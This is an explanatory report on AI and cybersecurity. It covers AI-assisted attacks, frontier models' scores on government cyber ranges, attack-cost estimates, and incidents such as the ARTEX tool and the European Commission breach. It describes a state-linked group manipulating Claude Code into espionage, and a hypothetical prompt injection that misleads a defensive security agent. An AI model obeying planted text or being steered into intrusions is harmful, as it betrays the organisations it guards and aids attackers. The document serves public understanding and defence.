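# Three ways AI affects cybersecurity: stronger attacks, stronger defence, and weaknesses in AI models themselves

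## What are the three ways AI affects cybersecurity?

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and their data from people who want to steal, change or disable them. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects that work in three ways. Attackers can use AI to break into systems with less time and skill. Defenders can use it to find weaknesses and catch intruders. AI systems are also software that holds data and carries out tasks, so attackers can target them directly. Public bodies in the United States and Europe now use some version of this division, though they order the parts differently and set different boundaries between them.

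All of this is part of a process much older than AI, in which someone finds a mistake in a program and others race to fix or exploit it.

### The life of a software flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Some flaws go unnoticed for years. Copy Fail, which came to light in spring 2026, was a flaw in the kernel, or core, of Linux, an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), a notice to the university's administrators, traces the flaw to a kernel version from 2017 and lists all the major versions of Linux as affected. Anyone with an ordinary account on an affected machine could use the flaw to take complete control of it.

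The security company Theori discovered the flaw. CyberScoop reported in *'Copy Fail' is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* that Theori had relied heavily on AI, and that some researchers found its AI-generated announcement unhelpful.

Someone who finds a flaw can use it, sell it, publish it or report it to the people who maintain the software. Theori reported it to the maintainers. According to UCLA's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability Copy Fail* (2026), another university's warning to its staff, the Linux security team received the report on 23 March, and the kernel's programmers had a patch in place on 1 April. A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability, and it protects only those who install it.

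On 22 April the flaw got its official number, CVE-2026-31431. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a single number so that everyone can be sure they mean the same one. CVEfeed's *Linux Kernel Incorrect Resource Transfer Between Spheres Vulnerability* (2026), a copy of the entry, shows what such a record contains: a short description, a publication date, a severity score (here 7.8 out of 10, or "high"), whether an attacker can use the flaw remotely (here no), and a mark if attackers are known to be using it. The description is mostly about the repair, in which programmers undid most of an earlier change that had made the code more complicated without any benefit.

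Copy Fail was publicly disclosed on 29 April. Within 24 hours an exploit, meaning a working way of using the vulnerability, was on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By 30 April there were reports of real attacks, and the University of Toronto put the number of exploits in circulation at 91 in its notice. According to a running log kept by Borecraft (2026), a small technical site, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit on 1 May, which gave federal civilian agencies until 15 May to patch. According to the same log, Microsoft's security team saw only preliminary testing of the exploit in those first days, with more activity expected. The earliest reported attacks may therefore have been mostly probing.

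Copy Fail was an emergency even though a fix had existed for four weeks when the flaw became public, because the fix still had to be installed on machines. Companies that distribute Linux have to fit the change into their own versions, and administrators then have to test it, install it and usually restart the machine. Microsoft, which ships a Linux kernel as an optional part of Windows, did not plan to release its patched version until 12 May. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation by the scientific bodies that advise the US government, explains that patching is slow because it takes coordination across teams and systems, and because a careless change can break something else. Remediation is the term for all the work needed to remove a flaw or an intruder, from writing a fix to installing it or cutting off access.

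A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers are already using when it becomes public, before a fix is available, though people often use the term for any alarming flaw. Copy Fail was not a zero-day, because the kernel's fix came first and the reported attacks came after disclosure. The distinction made little practical difference to anyone still waiting for Microsoft's May update.

### From a flaw to an intrusion

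An exploit alone does not amount to a break-in, which usually takes several stages. The intruder first learns which systems the target runs and who works there (reconnaissance). They then get in, perhaps through a flaw in an internet-facing machine, with a stolen password, or by sending a message that deceives an employee (social engineering). From the first machine they spread to others and gain higher privileges, and finally they do what they came for, such as copying files or locking them for ransom. Security specialists call this sequence a kill chain, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University explains as the steps hackers use to achieve their goals.

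Copy Fail belongs in the middle of that chain. It is very useful to an attacker who already has a foothold on the machine, but it can't provide that foothold, which is why the catalogue entry marks it as not remotely exploitable.

According to a common maxim, stated here by the National Academies, defenders must protect every asset all the time, while attackers need to succeed only once. That fairly describes how attackers get in, but a whole intrusion takes several successes in a row, and each gives the defender another chance to notice. AI could help attackers at every step, and it could also help defenders monitor more of those steps.

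### Language models and agents

Most of the recent concern is about language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training enables them to answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. Their answers depend on probability, so the same request can produce different replies. The National Academies note that even expert users may be unable to predict or explain what a model does in some situations. By contrast, when ordinary software fails, an engineer can usually trace the fault to a particular line of code.

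An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a company's mail system or a computer's command line, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps as well as answer questions. An agent asked to repair a faulty program can read the code, change it, run the tests, look at what failed and try again. This makes agents useful to both attackers and defenders, whose work consists largely of trying something and reacting to the result. It also means that an early mistake, or tampering by an outsider, can affect everything the agent does afterwards.

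AI in the broad sense has been part of security for much longer. For example, some software learns what normal traffic on a network looks like and flags the exceptions. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) decline to define AI, but they count search engines, scheduling systems and old-fashioned rule-based expert systems alongside language models. Their document is a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency whose voluntary security guidance many organisations follow.

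### The three channels

**AI as a tool for attackers.** According to the National Academies, AI can reduce the steps and time needed for reconnaissance, finding vulnerabilities and social engineering. Megas and colleagues single out the speed and scale of AI-enabled attacks, how easy they are to launch, and their ability to adapt. AI can let more people produce exploits, and sooner after a vulnerability is disclosed, without requiring a new kind of attack. An exploit for Copy Fail, for example, does the same thing to a server whether a person or a model wrote it.

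**AI as a tool for defenders.** A large organisation's monitoring systems raise far more alerts than its staff can read, and most are harmless. AI can pick out the serious ones and suggest what to do during an attack. Defenders can also use it to look for flaws in code before attackers find them, as Theori did, and to help decide which systems to restore first after an intrusion. Megas and colleagues report that some security teams are experimenting with groups of agents that identify attacks, act against them and check one another.

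**AI as a target.** Organisations now use AI to take restaurant orders, set insurance premiums and balance the load on power grids, according to the same draft. These systems have the usual software flaws, and the AI model adds others, because an attacker may be able to mislead it with the text it reads or corrupt the data it learns from. NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of such attacks in November, with a focus on agents. Megas and colleagues describe weaknesses in AI systems as harder to identify, verify and diagnose than those in other software, and some as inherent to the model or its training data. If that is right, some of these weaknesses can't be fixed the way Copy Fail was, with a patch nine days after the report, because there may be no faulty line of code to change.

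### Where the division comes from

The three-part scheme dates back to at least 2019. In *Preparing for the Future*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Ben Buchanan named three dimensions of AI and cybersecurity that deserved study. Buchanan was a senior fellow at CSET, whose news release, *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Threats* (2019), gives the hearing date as 22 October 2019. Within days The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, published much of the testimony as an article, *The Future of AI and Cybersecurity*, which added an estimate that only around 1% of AI research spending went to security.

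In testimony in 2019, Buchanan put the security of AI systems "first and most significant", ahead of offence and defence. Buchanan argued that AI systems would have the same sorts of flaw as other code, and that hackers would exploit them as they always had. Neural networks, the layered mathematical structures inside most modern AI, also brought a new class of risk, because an attacker could cause them to make bizarre errors or give up confidential information. Buchanan was more reserved about offence, because hackers often had no need of AI. Some of the most damaging attacks to that date had spread automatically, such as NotPetya in 2017, which cost at least ten billion dollars. More sophisticated automation might one day choose targets and find vulnerabilities, but this had not yet come to fruition. On defence, Buchanan saw a good deal of hype and wanted new AI tools compared with the automated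 tools that defenders already had, which is still a sensible test.

Later writers kept the same three parts but changed their order. Hoffman (2021), also at CSET, taught a seminar that covered offence first, defence second and "Hacking AI" third, though the order of a seminar outline is weak evidence of priorities. *Artificial intelligence and cybersecurity* (Car and Marcelin, 2024), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, began with the security of AI, as Buchanan had, but gave it a wider meaning. That meaning included technical standards and human oversight, which the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, as well as protection against attack.

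NIST's December 2025 draft gives organisations a job for each of the three ways AI affects cybersecurity. "Secure" means protecting their own AI systems, "Defend" means using AI in their own security work, and "Thwart" means preparing for attackers who use AI. NIST drew the three as overlapping circles. Barbara Cuthill, one of the draft's authors, said in NIST's announcement that every organisation would ultimately have to deal with all three. Even an organisation that uses no AI has to prepare for attackers who use it.

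NIST had planned a fuller draft for 2026. Public comment closed on 30 January and the agency held three working sessions in April and May, but in mid-November the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no later version. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use in place of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST's pages use it for the same technology as before, although the word usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

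The National Academies give the plainest formulation, in which AI is a tool for offensive operations, a tool for defensive operations, or a target. Their analysis concentrates on finding and fixing vulnerabilities and on the contest between attackers and defenders, so it gives less attention to weaknesses in AI systems themselves, which Buchanan put first. The shift is understandable because models had by then become much better at finding vulnerabilities and producing exploits, which was still speculative in 2019, but it does not show that AI systems had become safer to rely on.

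### Where the channels overlap

The National Academies add that the three perspectives are "not mutually exclusive", and Copy Fail shows one way they overlap. A company used AI to find the flaw so that others could fix it, which is defence. But attackers can use the same ability to find flaws, and once the finding was public, they knew about this one too. How much the defenders gained depended on how many machines got the patch before an exploit reached them.

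These effects overlap more closely when the defensive tool is itself an AI agent. Suppose a company uses an agent to guard its network. The agent reads system records and incoming mail, decides which alerts matter, and can disconnect machines. It must read text written by outsiders, because signs of an attack will appear there, so an intruder can plant text for it to read. If the agent treats that text as an instruction, a weakness called prompt injection, it might dismiss the one alert that would have exposed the intrusion or disconnect a server the company needs. The agent's access and authority make it useful for defence, but they also give intruders a reason to mislead it. If the intruder used a language model to write the text, the incident would involve all three ways AI affects cybersecurity.

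## How does AI make attacks faster and cheaper?

Serious intrusions are expensive largely because they take skilled people a long time. Someone has to study the target, find a way in, and then work through an unfamiliar network by trial and error, sometimes for weeks. AI makes an attack cheaper when it does some of this work instead. It makes much less difference to the work attackers had already automated, which was a good deal of it.

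In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the self-spreading WannaCry ransomware in 2017, argues that language models are slow compared with other automated attacks because they generate output one small piece at a time. He says a bare server connected to the internet would probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day. In 2003, a program called SQL Slammer took less than ten minutes to infect almost every vulnerable machine.

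### Where AI saves work

During reconnaissance, an intruder looks for information such as who approves a company's payments. Much of this information is public but scattered, and a language model can collect and summarise it quickly. But the main public tests start with access to the target's network, so they give little idea of how much time AI saves before an intruder gains that access.

A model can also write a fluent message in the recipient's own language that refers to their job and colleagues. Criminals did something similar without AI through Emotet, a network of hijacked computers that had infected 1.6 million systems by its takedown in January 2021. It searched victims' inboxes for unanswered messages and replied in their names. Criminals can also buy spam, malware and access to company networks as ready-made services, which MalwareTech considers cheaper and more effective than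 building the same things with AI. AI probably adds most to deception where a person would otherwise have to write to each target individually.

The saving is much clearer in the search for flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examines firms that received early access to Claude Mythos Preview to secure their own software. The AI company Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. It searches a program's code for likely weak points, tests each one, and reports what it finds with a working exploit. This used to take a skilled researcher weeks, and the model can do it across large codebases with little guidance.

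A model that is good at finding flaws is not necessarily good at exploiting them. A flaw may only crash a program, and an attacker still has to turn that crash into control of the machine. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, a later model, had become better at identifying vulnerabilities but was substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

At least in ransomware attacks, people still do most of the work of spreading to other machines and gaining higher privileges after the first break-in. An AI agent could take over this work. Hutchins doubts that it requires AI, because the usual routes through a company network vary so little that an ordinary script could follow them. Hutchins suspects that criminals haven't bothered to write such a script because they already succeed often enough.

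Intruders have become faster. The security company CrowdStrike measures breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine or account to another machine or to higher privileges. In 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. But the average was already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and MalwareTech finds little evidence that generative AI explains the decline since then.

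An attacker can also run many copies of an agent at once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 0.3, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. Running them in parallel takes no longer than the slowest attempt, and is much easier than hiring ten skilled people. The formula overstates the chance of success against a single target, because attempts on the same network tend to fail for the same reasons and each failure may alert the victim. It is more accurate when the attacker will accept any victim out of thousands.

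The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber defence, judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, made a similar point in November. He was worried that attackers can now find and exploit large numbers of old vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated for far too long (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

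### Skilled attackers, novices and agents

How much AI helps an attack depends on who is using it. Skilled attackers save time by handing tedious work to a model, and they can recognise wrong answers and redirect the model when it gets stuck. Novices gain abilities they never had, but may not be able to spot errors or make use of correct answers. An AI agent acting alone needs a person only at the start, to give it a goal and a connection to the target.

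Public tests mostly measure agents acting alone, probably because such runs are the easiest to repeat and score. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also describes this ability in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September. OpenAI says that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing it throughout. OpenAI calls this level of ability "Critical", and GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach it.

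Results for agents are also evidence of what human attackers can do with them. An expert steering an agent should usually do at least as well as the agent alone. A novice who can get an agent running gets most of its capability, so the novice's lack of skill matters less as agents improve. The novice still has to reach the target's network and find a model that will help with the attack, since the public versions of the strongest models have safeguards against this use.

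### Hacking exercises, practice networks and exploit tests

The most detailed public results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. Its simplest test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI grades these exercises by the experience a person would typically need, from roughly one to three years in cybersecurity for an apprentice exercise to at least ten years for an expert one, according to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. No model could complete an expert exercise before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

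Each exercise tests a single skill, but an intruder has to carry out dozens of steps in a workable order and use what one step reveals in the next. To test this, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are artificial networks for practising attack or defence. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

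Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that developers charge for. Mythos Preview was the first model AISI had seen complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Most of that gain came from the three complete runs, which account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps Mythos Preview completed across all ten attempts. The seven failed runs must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average.

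The scores depend on the token budget as well as the model. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget. The scores also went out of date quickly. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, an industrial control system range that the April version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10.

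AISI tracks AI progress in cyber ability using time horizons, the length of the tasks a model can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend.

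Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, includes the objection that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. That is a fair argument against treating Mythos Preview as unique, but the general advance in AI's cyber capabilities is harder to dismiss when two companies have reached the same level.

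The two models were further apart at developing exploits. ExploitBench, a test that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has used, measures the share of attack goals a model achieves when it tries to produce working exploits for software flaws in a controlled environment. Mosk gives scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's best public model. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, so ExploitBench can no longer show which of the strongest models is better. On a different exploit test, ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4%.

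Flaws in a test environment may be easier to exploit than flaws in products that people use. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI on 226 challenges that used current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, without planted flaws or a prepared route of attack. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%) and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (15%), according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a common web browser and an up-to-date mobile device. The testers had switched off one of the browser's protections, so an attacker would need another flaw to take it over completely under ordinary settings.

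Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Astra scored higher on challenges that Irregular had classed as hard (39%) than on those classed as medium (30%). Sol also did slightly better on the hard ones. Predictions of difficulty seem to be a poor guide to what a model will struggle with. On multi-stage operations, where the model has to plan and recover from its own failures, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra.

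### A network with no planted way in

The Last Ones had no active defenders, little defensive software, and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so in April AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It follows many recommended security practices, and AISI did not plant a route for the models to find. The range took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design.

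AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, gained control of the research part of the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished; an infrastructure problem ended the twelfth early. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although OpenAI had released all three models between July and November.

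Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

The agents received a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes them forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building or repairing their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is strong evidence of a high success rate on this particular network. If its true success rate there were 78% or lower, it would succeed twelve times in a row at most about 5% of the time.

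It is much harder to say how the models would do elsewhere. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no real users. It also runs entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they worked badly with its test set-up, and the machines had only the patches available before September 2026. A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though it did not give them any login details. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so members of the public would not get the same performance.

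Many real networks could be easier to attack than Zero Energy, which had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that often give an intruder an easier way in. AISI also noted that the models might do better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a person to guide them. It did not test how much they would add to a human attacker's own abilities, which may be the more relevant question for professional criminals. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 in September as one of its two strongest models to date for cyber work. AISI has not yet reported results on Zero Energy for other companies' models, but it expects to test them in future.

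The range's most important omission was human defenders. Its machines had automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would give an alert security team a long time to notice the intrusion and cut off access. Irregular's results suggest that models have improved least at evading detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% in Irregular's evasion exercises, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but got full marks in those on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This may not contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" can mean anything from good practice with a few gaps to a product that specialists have spent years securing.

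The NCSC responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a trade site's account of the post, the agency warned against reading the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". It thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into a proportion of British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its recommended standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable. Detection is of little help, however, to an organisation where nobody monitors alerts overnight or at weekends.

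### What a successful attack costs

Whether abilities like these lead to more attacks depends partly on price. In the MalwareTech essay, Hutchins used AISI's April result to estimate that a 100-million-token attempt with Mythos Preview would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the share of tokens the model wrote, since written tokens cost more than those it read. If an attempt costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so a success costs *C*/*p*. At a 30% success rate, that is about $8,000 to $42,000.

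Hutchins argued that a criminal could easily hire several human operators for that money. AISI's estimate that a human expert would need 20 hours supports his argument, because Mythos Preview's success would then have cost as much as paying that expert between about $400 and $2,100 an hour.

The estimate was a reasonable first attempt, but both of its inputs are uncertain. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. That range alone would put the cost of a success anywhere between just under $4,000 and nearly $190,000.

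Hutchins's estimate of the cost per attempt is probably too high. An agent rereads the growing record of its work at almost every step, so most of its tokens are likely input, and developers commonly charge much less for text that the model has already processed. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token cyber range run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at roughly $85, or 85 cents per million tokens. Opus is cheaper than Mythos Preview, so this figure can't directly replace Hutchins's, but it suggests that even the low end of Hutchins's estimate was too high.

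The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often on the same range, which halves the cost of a success if nothing else changes. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is also cheaper to use, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). By Hutchins's method, an attempt with it would cost $800 to $4,000. The table assumes, for illustration, that Mythos 5.2 would succeed as often as the May version of Mythos Preview. The figures for OpenAI's models are AISI's median costs per success, as Zorz reports them.

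| Model and range | Cost of one attempt | Successes | Cost of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April, The Last Ones | $2,500–12,500 | 3 of 10 | $8,000–42,000 |
| Mythos Preview, May, The Last Ones | $2,500–12,500 | 6 of 10 | $4,200–21,000 |
| Mythos 5.2, November, The Last Ones | $800–4,000 | 60% (assumed) | $1,300–6,700 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | $429 | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | $168 | 12 of 12 | $168 |

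Part of the drop in cost comes from better accounting, because the Mythos figures apply list prices to a full token budget, while the OpenAI figures are estimates for the tokens the models used. The drop is still very large, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 is about a fiftieth of Hutchins's lowest figure, and the model succeeded against a much better defended network. If a human expert needed only 20 hours for Zero Energy, as for the easier range, the model's cost would be $8.40 per hour of expert work. Hutchins's comparison with hired operators made sense for Mythos Preview in April, but it no longer does for an attacker who can get a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards.

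The $168 covers use of the model, but not the work of setting up the agent and getting it into a position to reach the target. It also applies only if nobody interferes. If defenders stopped nine attempts in ten, the average cost of a success would rise tenfold to $1,680, and each failed attempt would give investigators a lead. That cost would not deter a gang that expects a large ransom, but it might deter attacks on a small firm with little worth stealing.

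Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, are even cheaper per attempt. AISI estimated the cost of a 100-million-token range run at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from Chinese developers. On The Last Ones, however, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 only until step 11 of 32, then stalled. AISI judged that these models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC expects open models to become comparable in ability to the Astra models during 2027. An attacker could then attempt something like the Zero Energy attack without getting past a developer's safeguards.

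## What have attackers done with AI so far?

Until the summer of 2026, few AI-assisted attacks had been publicly documented, and much of the information came from the companies whose models the attackers had used. In July a programmer released a free tool that runs AI agents against computer networks. By early December the British and American governments were both warning about attacks with such tools, and the victims included the European Commission.

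### The first cases

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals had used its Claude models against healthcare organisations, government bodies and other targets. *Cybersecurity Risks and Artificial Intelligence* (Uthoff, 2026) describes how Claude helped the criminals study their targets, break into networks, set the ransom and write the demands.

Anthropic disclosed a more ambitious operation that November. A group it linked to the Chinese state had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into helping with espionage against about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude helped with reconnaissance and planning, with limited human involvement. Anthropic said only a few of the break-ins succeeded.

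Anthropic could read the instructions the attackers gave its model, so there is little doubt that they used AI. Outsiders have to rely more on Anthropic's word for who the attackers were and how much the model did unaided. Anthropic sells the model, so it has a commercial interest in how capable and well policed the model appears.

In February 2026, reports emerged of a break-in at several Mexican government agencies. The security firm Gambit counted nine agencies and traced the attack to a single operator using two AI platforms. According to Uthoff, the attacker gave Claude Code more than 1,000 prompts, and the model produced exploits and automated the theft of data. The case is good evidence that AI can make one person far more productive, but weaker evidence that it can run an attack alone, because that many prompts amounts to a lot of supervision.

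Google's Threat Intelligence Group announced in May 2026 that it had discovered a zero-day exploit, which it argued was the first developed with AI. Google's claim is harder to establish than Anthropic's claim about the use of its own model, because without the developer's exchanges with a model, investigators have to judge from the code and other traces. Earlier AI-developed exploits may also have gone unrecognised. If Google is right, the case matters because the exploit used a previously unknown flaw, while most of the AI-assisted attacks that followed relied on known ones.

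These incidents proved that attackers could use AI, but gave little indication of how many did. On 22 June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, warned that advanced AI would probably raise cyber risk within months. According to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the agencies had already seen AI make intrusions more efficient. Three months later, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.

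### A free tool for attackers

By then attackers had started using ARTEX, the tool released in July. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing, in which an organisation has someone attack its systems to find weak points. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, traces malicious use back to at least August.

ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to another developer's language model. The user then states a goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents works towards it with little further human input. In installations that attackers controlled, investigators mostly found Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek. Anthropic could detect the misuse of its own model in the Claude cases, but an attacker with ARTEX can switch to another model, including one that no developer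 monitors.

The developer took the code off GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse, and denied responsibility for crimes others had committed with it (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). The withdrawal didn't have much effect because other people had already copied and adapted the code, and a commercial version was also available.

The FBI's November alert gives figures for two campaigns. In South Korea, attackers seeking money stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another campaign hit customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that stores copies of organisations' data. Those attackers could have reached more than 2,250 separate customer accounts ("downstream tenants"), though they did not necessarily steal from each one. A Wall Street Journal story that Greig cites links ARTEX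 to hacks in Japan as well.

Some intrusions took less than three hours from the choice of a target to privileged access. In a case from Argentina, an AI agent found and exploited a flaw in 90 minutes. The attacker picked a healthcare organisation and asked the agent to find a way in, without telling it how to study the target or which services to try. The flaw was a type that programmers have known about since the 1990s. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, described the case at a conference in November (Johnson, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026).

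The attacker in Argentina needed far less effort than the one in Mexico, at least for the first break-in. Two cases are too few to show a trend, and Loui's company sells protection against such attacks. But Loui could describe what the attacker had typed, which is much better evidence than a guess based on the attack's speed.

### The attack on the European Commission

On 22 October the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, detected an attack on its systems. It took several applications offline as a precaution and confirmed the attack four days later after an initial investigation, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The public learned of the attack only on 19 November, when POLITICO reported it and Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed it.

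Regnier said the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but would not name it. POLITICO reported that CERT-EU, the security service for EU institutions, had identified the tool as ARTEX. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services. The public accounts don't show how much of the disruption the attackers caused and how much came from the Commission taking its own services offline.

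Investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting all staff, and Regnier knew of no ransom demand. But the Commission had notified "affected individuals", which suggests the attackers reached at least some people's data. Most applications were working again by 19 November. Regnier declined to estimate the scale of the attack or confirm that it was over.

The October attack was the first involving an AI tool that the EU had reported, according to *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), an Associated Press story in Deccan Chronicle. It was also the third cyber incident that the Commission had disclosed in 2026, after breaches in January and March that it had not attributed to AI. Regnier called the October attack an "AI-generated cybercampaign", according to Cameron's *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (2026). Nothing the Commission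 has published supports the idea that the campaign ran without human direction, though the phrase could suggest it.

### Old weaknesses at a lower price

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed incidents across several sectors to "agentic offensive frameworks", its term for tools like ARTEX, and named five others. The effects ranged from outages to the compromise of whole systems.

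The agency also said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new. They were oversights that an organisation might have missed for years, such as a forgotten digital key or an unprotected connection between two programs. The tools also did not give a typical attacker any capability they could not already have had. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) lists what the NCSC thought had changed: the agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, adapt immediately when something fails, and cost little to run in large numbers.

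Cheaper attacks can change who is worth attacking, even if they use no new weakness and give attackers no new capability. An attempt makes financial sense when the chance of success, multiplied by the expected gain, exceeds the cost. Suppose that a small firm would pay $20,000 to get its files back. If an attempt takes $2,000 of a skilled person's time, it needs a 10% chance of success to break even. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $50, a 0.25% chance is enough. A firm with little money and only a few obscure weaknesses can therefore become a reasonable target without any change in its systems.

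AI agents' persistence also helps attackers. A person who has spent an afternoon on a company's main website may skip an old supplier portal, but an agent can check both. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at finding such neglected systems. The attacks are noisy, which makes them easier to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be quieter. The agency also said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

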